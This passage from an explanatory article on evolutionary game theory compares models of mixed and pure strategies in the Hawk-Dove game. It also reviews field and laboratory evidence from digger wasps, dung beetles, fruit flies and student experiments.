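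The table compares the two cases for small mutations, with β = 0.1. Each number is a mutant's chance of replacing its parent type, divided by the chance for a neutral mutant. The rows with hawks use the reduction to the line of equilibria.

| Residents | Mutant's probability of hawk | 10,000 animals | 1,000,000 animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 type only | 0.32 | 16 | 1,600 |
| 0.32 type only | 0.30 | 0.000004 | practically 0 |
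| 0.30 type and pure hawks | 0.32 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 0.32 type and pure hawks | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A population of 10,000 almost never moves from 0.32 back to 0.30 without hawks, but when hawks are present it makes that move nearly as often as the reverse.

To estimate how far the type can wander, Nunn and colleagues replace the true pull toward p* with a constant that deliberately overstates it. The typical distance from p* then depends on this constant but not on population size. They conclude that noise can produce a long-lasting polymorphism. It lasts because selection fails to bring the wandering type back, not because selection drives two types apart, as it does at an evolutionary branching point.

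This calculation starts with the hawks already present, so it does not show how often they would become established. They could arise through a single large mutation. If everyone plays hawk with probability 0.2, a pure hawk earns 1.4 and the residents earn 0.92. If the hawk's descendants survive the first few generations, they increase to 37.5 per cent of the population, where the average probability of playing hawk is one half. If a mutant playing 0.25 had spread first, followed by others slightly closer to p*, the population could have approached p* with only one type. The population that forms can therefore depend on the order in which mutants happen to arrive.

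The wandering can also end the polymorphism. As the less hawkish type approaches p*, fewer hawks are needed to keep average play at p*, so chance can eliminate them more easily. Among 10,000 animals with β = 0.1, pure hawks would last about 10³⁵ generations alongside a type that plays hawk 30 per cent of the time, about 10¹⁰ at 40 per cent, and about 20,000 at 45 per cent. Once the hawks are gone, selection again holds the remaining type near p*.

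### The average abundance of every strategy

Tarnita and colleagues studied repeated mutation by calculating each strategy's average abundance over a very long time, rather than following which types are present. In their model, an offspring inherits its parent's strategy with probability 1 − u. Otherwise it receives a new strategy, whose probability of playing hawk is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Selection favours a strategy if its average abundance is higher than it would be without selection.

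Tarnita and colleagues built on a theorem by Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, which gives the corresponding averages for any number of pure strategies. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into many small steps, treated each step as a separate pure strategy, and then let the step size shrink to zero. Their results require a large population and selection so weak that its strength multiplied by the population size, N, is still small.

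When mutation is rare, only two strategies usually compete at once. Selection then favours strategy p if

E(p, p) + E(p, q) − E(q, p) − E(q, q)

is positive when averaged over all possible rivals q. In the Hawk-Dove game, this means that p must be closer to p* than a random mutant typically is, with distances averaged as squares. If p* is one half, selection favours strategies that play hawk between 21 and 79 per cent of the time, and p* itself is the most common. The differences are small because selection is weak. When Nβ is 0.1, the density of animals near p* is about 0.8 per cent above the average, and the density near either pure strategy is about 1.7 per cent below it.

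When mutation is frequent, all strategies remain about equally common, so a random opponent plays hawk half the time. If p* is below one half, dove earns more against such an opponent, and pure dove is the most common strategy. If p* is above one half, hawk earns more, and pure hawk is the most common. If p* is exactly one half, both actions earn the same and selection favours no strategy.

For intermediate rates, the condition is the low-mutation expression plus μ times the high-mutation one, where μ = Nu is the average number of mutants per generation. Tarnita and colleagues say that they have no intuitive explanation for this simple relationship. It implies that the most common strategy plays hawk with probability

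p* + (μ/2)(p* − 1/2),

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. With V = 2 and C = 5, p* is 0.4. At one mutant per generation the most common strategy plays hawk with probability 0.35, and above eight mutants per generation it is pure dove. Simulations with only ten animals came close to the predicted abundances at one mutant per generation.

Selection favours p* at every finite mutation rate unless p* is one half and mutation is so frequent that selection has no effect. But p* is the most common strategy only if mutation is extremely rare or p* is one half. Tarnita and colleagues write that p* is "never the best" for any positive mutation rate, but there is an exception in their formula when p* is one half.

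### Do mixed strategies change the contest between pure ones?

Tarnita and colleagues also compared games in which only pure strategies can arise with games that allow every mixture. They proved that under weak selection, allowing mixtures never changes how the pure strategies rank by frequency. This holds for any number of actions and any mutation rate.

Selection may favour a pure strategy when only pure strategies can arise, but not when mixed strategies can arise too. Suppose that p* is 0.6 and mutation is rare. Selection favours hawk if the only alternative is dove. If mixed strategies can also arise, selection opposes both hawk and dove, although hawk remains the more common of the two. Selection then favours hawk only if p* is above two-thirds. When mutation is frequent, selection favours a pure strategy under the same conditions whether or not mixed strategies can arise.

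### Comparing the two models

The models differ in how strongly selection acts, which mutants can arise, and what they measure:

| | Nunn and colleagues | Tarnita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Strong enough to return average play to p* before drift eliminates a type | So weak that Nβ is small |
| New mutants | Slightly different from their parents in the two cases | Any strategy, regardless of the parent's |
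| Time between mutants | Longer than about N generations, but far from exponentially long | Any |
| What the model predicts | Which types coexist, and how far they wander from p* | How common each strategy is over a long time |

An average over time cannot show whether a population is polymorphic. If pure hawks have an average abundance of 10 per cent, they might make up a tenth of every generation, or they might make up the whole population a tenth of the time. Tarnita and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not give the probability of each population state. Nunn and colleagues' method describes coexisting types, but their two cases do not show how often populations have one type or two in the long run.

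When one type always takes over before the next appears, the exponential formula for the residents' strategy, with half the exponent for the Moran process, reduces to Tarnita and colleagues' low-mutation result if Nβ is small. The formula gives a bell-shaped curve that is almost flat under very weak selection and has a narrow peak around p* in a large population under stronger selection. But stronger selection makes types on opposite sides of p* coexist for longer, so the formula then holds only if mutation is much rarer.

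*Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) argues that weak selection is the most relevant limit in biology because evolutionary change typically involves small selective differences. But in a population of 10,000, Nβ is small only if β is well below 0.0001. If contests over territory or mates affect reproduction more strongly than that, Nunn and colleagues' assumptions fit better.

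The outcome also depends on which mutations are likely. In two models of cooperation, García and Traulsen (*The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, 2012) replaced the usual assumption that all mutations are equally likely and found less cooperation in both. In the Hawk-Dove game, large mutations can establish a type on the other side of p* in one step, whereas small ones usually bring a single type close to p* first.

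Mutation can select one population from the line of equilibria even without chance. Bomze and Burger (1995), in *Stability by Mutation in Evolutionary Games*, added mutation to a deterministic model that allows every mixed strategy, and found that mutation replaces such continuous sets of equilibria with isolated, stable ones. For example, suppose p* is one half and each mutant is equally likely to have any probability of playing hawk. In an infinite population, selection keeps average play at one half but does not remove the variety that mutation adds. However rare the mutants are, every probability of playing hawk eventually becomes equally common.

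## Do real populations mix within individuals or between them?

Theory allows both kinds of population, so biologists have to find out by observation which kind a real population is. Most of the evidence concerns alternative ways of nesting or mating. Many species have such alternatives, but there is little proof that individuals choose between them at random.

### What would count as evidence

A study would show that selection maintains a mix of actions if it found that the actions do equally well on average and that each does worse as it becomes more common. Equal success alone is weak evidence, because it could be a coincidence, and a small study might miss a real difference. An experimenter could test for frequency dependence by removing some of the hawks and checking whether the remaining hawks do better.

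Both observations are equally likely with pure and with mixed strategists, so researchers also need records of the same individuals over time. If p* is one half and mixed strategists randomise at every contest, the correlation between an animal's actions in two contests equals the share of pure strategists in the population. It is 1 if everyone is a pure strategist, 0 if everyone mixes, and 0.6 in the earlier blend with 40 per cent mixed strategists. Short records can mislead, because one mixed strategist in 16 will do the same thing in five contests in a row and look like a pure strategist.

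Animals may also use a conditional strategy, in which every animal inherits the same rule for choosing an action based on its size, age or circumstances. The table compares the four cases, assuming asexual reproduction.

| Type of animal | Average success of the actions | One animal over time | Offspring of an animal that plays hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure strategist | Equal | Never changes | All hawks |
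| Mixed strategist, randomising at each contest | Equal | Changes at random | Mix in the same way |
| Mixed strategist, randomising once at birth | Equal | Never changes | Hawks and doves |
| Conditional strategist | Usually unequal | Changes if its condition does | Depends on the offspring's own condition |

### Digger wasps

The classic candidate for mixing within individuals is the great golden digger wasp of North America. Each female works alone, digging a burrow, stocking it with paralysed katydids, laying an egg on them and sealing the entrance. Sometimes, instead of digging, she moves into a burrow that another wasp has dug. Jane Brockmann recorded nearly everything that individually marked females did in two populations, and her records show how much time each wasp spent on each nest. She watched 73 marked wasps in Michigan from 1972 to 1975 and 33 in New Hampshire in 1975.

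Brockmann, Grafen and Dawkins (1979), in *Evolutionarily stable nesting strategy in a digger wasp*, used the records to test two models. In one, some wasps start burrows and others join them, and the wasps that start burrows do better when another joins. The data decisively rejected this model. Two wasps that share a burrow fight whenever they meet, and only one of them lays an egg there.

In the other model, wasps either dig or enter. Diggers often abandon burrows that have become temporarily unsuitable, and a wasp that enters an abandoned one saves herself the digging. But she cannot tell whether the owner has gone. In an endnote to *The Selfish Gene*, reproduced in quotables' *selfish gene menagerie* (2018), Dawkins explains that an enterer may stock a burrow for days, only to find that the other occupant has laid her egg and sealed it. Entering pays better than digging when many wasps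 dig, because there are plenty of empty burrows, and worse when many enter, because empty burrows become scarce.

At equilibrium, digging and entering should be equally successful. The measure of success has to account for time, because a wasp that spends days on one burrow cannot spend them on another. Brockmann and colleagues therefore treated each choice as a "decision" that commits the wasp's future time, and compared the success of decisions rather than of individual wasps. The model's quantitative predictions fitted the New Hampshire population very well, but not the Michigan one.

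According to Dawkins's endnote, the detailed evidence from New Hampshire suggests that each wasp had some probability of digging and some of entering, rather than specializing in one. The poor fit in Michigan does not suggest specialists either, because pure diggers and pure enterers would also have to do equally well to coexist.

The New Hampshire result is good evidence that digging and entering were in balance and that the same wasps did both, but weaker evidence that they chose at random. A wasp might enter whenever she comes across an open burrow and dig otherwise, and a whole summer's records could then look much like random choice.

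### Animals that choose according to their condition

Gross (1996), in *Alternative reproductive strategies and tactics*, reviewed the different ways in which members of one sex reproduce, such as fighting for mates or sneaking matings. To identify a mixed strategy, he required evidence that the alternatives are equally successful, that their success depends on how common they are, that the animals do not differ genetically in their strategy, and that chance alone determines what each one does. He found no documented case. He wrote that later work had failed to support some earlier candidates and that biologists had misclassified others.

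He found hundreds of examples that looked like conditional strategies. In some dung beetles, well-fed larvae grow into large males that have big horns and fight for females. Smaller larvae grow into males that have tiny horns or none and try to sneak matings. Experimenters can change which kind of male a larva becomes by changing its diet. Among horseshoe crabs, younger males in good condition pair with females, while older males in poor condition gather round the pairs as satellites. DNA tests showed that satellite males fertilised about 40 per cent of a female's eggs, and paired males about 60 per cent.

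Which tactic an animal uses often depends on how it compares with its rivals, not just on its own condition. Gross gives the example of a 10-centimetre animal that sneaks if its rival measures 15 centimetres but fights if its rival measures 5.

The Hawk-Dove game shows how a conditional strategy can produce the same average play as the two populations compared so far. Keep V = 2, but let the cost of a fight, C, depend on the animal's own size, falling evenly from 6 for the smallest animal to 2 for the largest. The median animal's cost is 4, as before. Suppose that every animal inherits the rule "play hawk if you are larger than the median". Half the population then plays hawk, and the payoffs are:

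| | If it plays hawk | If it plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest animal | 0 | 0.5 |
| Median animal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest animal | 1 | 0.5 |

No animal would gain by breaking the rule. The two actions do equally well only for the median animal, which is at the point Gross calls the switchpoint. Animals that play hawk average 0.75, and those that play dove average 0.5. A biologist who expected equal success would wrongly conclude that the population was not at equilibrium.

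Conditional strategists also earn more in this example, averaging 0.625. Inherited types that ignore size average 0.5, whether they always play hawk, always play dove or randomise. This lead of 0.125 is much larger than the tiny differences between pure and mixed strategists. If animals differ in fighting ability and can detect the difference, selection should therefore favour using that information over playing a pure or mixed strategy that ignores it.

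The evidence for conditional strategies was incomplete too. Gross listed five characteristics that would establish one, including equal success of the tactics at the switchpoint, and acknowledged that no study had demonstrated them all. Even when every male dung beetle follows the same conditional rule, horns can run in families because large males may have large sons. Gross therefore wanted proof that particular versions of a gene determine the tactic before anyone called it a genetic polymorphism.

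### Populations with inherited types

Some species do seem to contain pure strategists. Gross discussed three candidates:

- In a marine isopod, a small crustacean that breeds inside sponges, large males fight, medium-sized ones mimic females and small ones sneak. Three versions of one gene appear to determine which kind a male becomes.
- In a swordtail fish, three versions of a gene on the Y chromosome appear to produce males that court, sneak or do both.
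- In the ruff, a wading bird, dark males defend small courts on the display ground, and white satellite males share them. A breeding study traced the difference to two versions of one gene.

Researchers had calculated equal success for the isopods and the swordtails, but the isopod calculation left out differences in survival and age at maturity, and the swordtail estimates were imprecise. Nobody had completely measured success in the ruff, or tested for frequency dependence in any of the three. By 1996, only two field studies of alternative tactics in any species had tested for it.

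Later work has added examples of both inherited and conditional tactics. *Should Attractive Males Sneak* (2013) cites the side-blotched lizard, whose males have three genetically determined strategies that keep one another in check, as in rock-paper-scissors. It also cites a conditional tactic in natterjack toads, whose males stop calling and wait as satellites when a male with a high-quality call is nearby.

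*Conditional monogyny* (2012), a field study of spiders, describes a conditional strategy that could be mistaken for random mixing if an observer did not record the conditions. Some males mated with one female and others with two, depending on the quality of the first female they met, whether the next available female had already mated, and the time of day of the first mating. The two tactics also differed in success, which is further evidence of a conditional strategy.

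Biologists still disagree about how common each arrangement is. *Alternative mating strategies in the Wellington tree weta expressed via genetic polymorphism* (2024) attributes the different kinds of male in a large New Zealand insect to genetic differences, and reports little consensus on what produces alternative tactics in general. *Male reproductive tactics in house mice* (2025) notes in its introduction that tactics may be genetic, irreversible or flexible, and gives the example of male striped mice, which can switch from defending a territory to roaming.

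The categories can also overlap. Starks and Fefferman (2006), in *Polistes nest founding behavior*, modelled paper wasps that may start a nest alone, start one with others, seize a defended nest or adopt an abandoned one. In their model, a wasp's best choice depends both on its condition and on what other wasps do. If the same is true of digger wasps, frequency dependence could balance digging and entering without any wasp choosing at random.

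The terms also continue to cause confusion. A 2026 review, *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, describes a polymorphism maintained by frequency dependence as a type of evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), but in the terms used here it would be an evolutionarily stable state.

### Flies that differ without inheriting the difference

Better evidence of randomness comes from fruit flies, though not from a game between them. In the preprint *Bet-hedging, seasons and the evolution of behavioral diversity in Drosophila*, Kain, Zhang and colleagues measured the light and temperature preferences of flies bred from a single wild female. They put each of 219 flies alone in a tube with a lit end and a shaded end, and recorded its position 24 times at ten-minute intervals. On average, the flies chose light 32 per cent of the time, but individuals differed more than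 chance would explain. Another 41 flies could move along a strip that ranged from 18 to 30°C. Their average preference was 22.7°C, with a standard deviation of 1.4°C between flies.

To test whether the differences were genetic, Kain and colleagues mated siblings for ten generations, which removes most genetic variation. The flies' preferences remained as varied as before. The researchers also mated flies that shared a preference for light or shade, and the offspring's preferences did not resemble their parents'. In a population of pure strategists, inbreeding would have reduced the variation and offspring would have resembled their parents, so the flies look like mixed strategists whose preferences are set by chance early in life.

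Most of the variation in the flies' choices was within individuals, however, so the flies were not lifelong specialists like pure hawks. The share of light choices had a standard deviation of 0.13 between flies, and chance alone would produce about 0.10 in 24 trials. Even if the whole 0.13 reflected real differences, the correlation between two choices by the same fly would be only about 0.08. A slight preference could still affect how much heat a fly experiences over its life.

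It is less certain whether this variety is an adaptation. In simulations of a Massachusetts breeding season from April to October, the population of flies with random preferences ended about 2 per cent larger than the population of flies that inherited their mothers' preferences. Inherited preferences shifted towards warmth in spring, which harmed the flies in summer. Random preferences had no advantage when the temperature stayed constant. But the simulations took the amount of variety as given, so they did not test whether varied flies do better than uniform ones.

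A fly's preferences can also change during its life. Maloney, Ye and colleagues, in *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*, tracked 252 flies in circular arenas for up to 30 days and measured how often each one circled clockwise or anticlockwise. Individual biases lasted for hours or days but slowly changed, and no outside cue explained the changes. The researchers call this drift, but it is unrelated to random drift in the frequencies of types.

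They then tested flies from ten genetic lines in a Y-shaped maze, three times a week for three weeks. The lines differed in how varied the flies were at the start of adulthood and in how fast each fly's bias changed. These two traits varied independently, so selection could in principle alter one without the other. Drugs that raised or lowered serotonin made the flies less consistent from day to day. The effect of a mutation in a gene for making serotonin was less clear.

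These flies fall between an animal that randomises at every contest and one that randomises once at birth. An experimenter who watched one fly for an hour might call it a specialist, but would see its behaviour change over a month.

Maloney and colleagues also worked out when such changes would pay. Suppose that the environment has two states and switches from one to the other with probability p each day, and that an animal survives only if its behaviour matches the current state. All of today's survivors match today's state. If a fraction f of them change their behaviour overnight, the long-run growth rate depends on f through

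p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This is largest when f = p, so if the environment changes on one day in ten, a tenth of the animals should change each day. In a more realistic model, very fast fluctuations averaged out and so favoured neither kind of variety. Slower ones favoured changes within an animal's life, and still slower ones favoured differences present from the start of adulthood.

### People playing Hawk-Dove

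In a laboratory, experimenters can control the payoffs and record every action, which is rarely possible in the field. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, ran seven sessions with twelve students and one with ten, each consisting of 20 two-minute periods. The students could switch between hawk and dove, labelled A and B, as often as they liked, and they earned money continuously according to what the others were doing. The resource was worth 12 and a fight cost 18, so the equilibrium mix was two-thirds hawk. Everyone also received a fixed 3, so both actions earned 5 at equilibrium, compared with 9 each if everyone had played dove.

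In half the periods, each student played against all the others. The computer assigned the first actions at random, so Hawk play began near 50 per cent. It rose to about 67 per cent within seconds and stayed close to that level, and the two actions earned nearly the same.

In the other periods, the computer divided the students into two groups, and each student played only against the other group. Nobody told the students which arrangement they were playing under. As with the two species competing for nest holes, theory predicts that one group will come to play hawk and the other dove. By the end of a period, hawk play in the two groups differed by about 60 percentage points on average. The same groups differed by 23 points when everyone played everyone, close to the 21 points expected by chance.

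The group average reached equilibrium without everyone mixing in the same way. In the last five periods in which everyone played everyone, about half of the students who mostly played hawk did so at least 80 per cent of the time, and about a third at least 90 per cent. About 10 per cent of students switched each second. If every student had switched at random at that rate while playing hawk two-thirds of the time, only about one in six of the mostly hawkish students would have reached 80 per cent. Students who mostly played dove were less consistent, typically playing hawk more than a third of the time.

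The students were therefore neither a population of pure strategists nor one of identical mixed strategists. They had little reason to become either, because both actions had almost equal payoffs. Only about 60 per cent were using the better action at any moment. Because the students were learning rather than reproducing, the experiment shows how people reach an equilibrium mix, but not which inherited type would spread.

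Friedman had found similar specialisation in 1996, in experiments where players chose in separate rounds. According to Oprea and colleagues, he explained it with a version of Harsanyi's idea of purification. Each player values the outcomes slightly differently, perhaps because some dislike risk or enjoy winning, so each has a definite preference for one action. The players' choices then add up to the equilibrium mix even if nobody randomises. On this explanation, the specialists resemble conditional strategists, except that their choices depend on taste instead of size.
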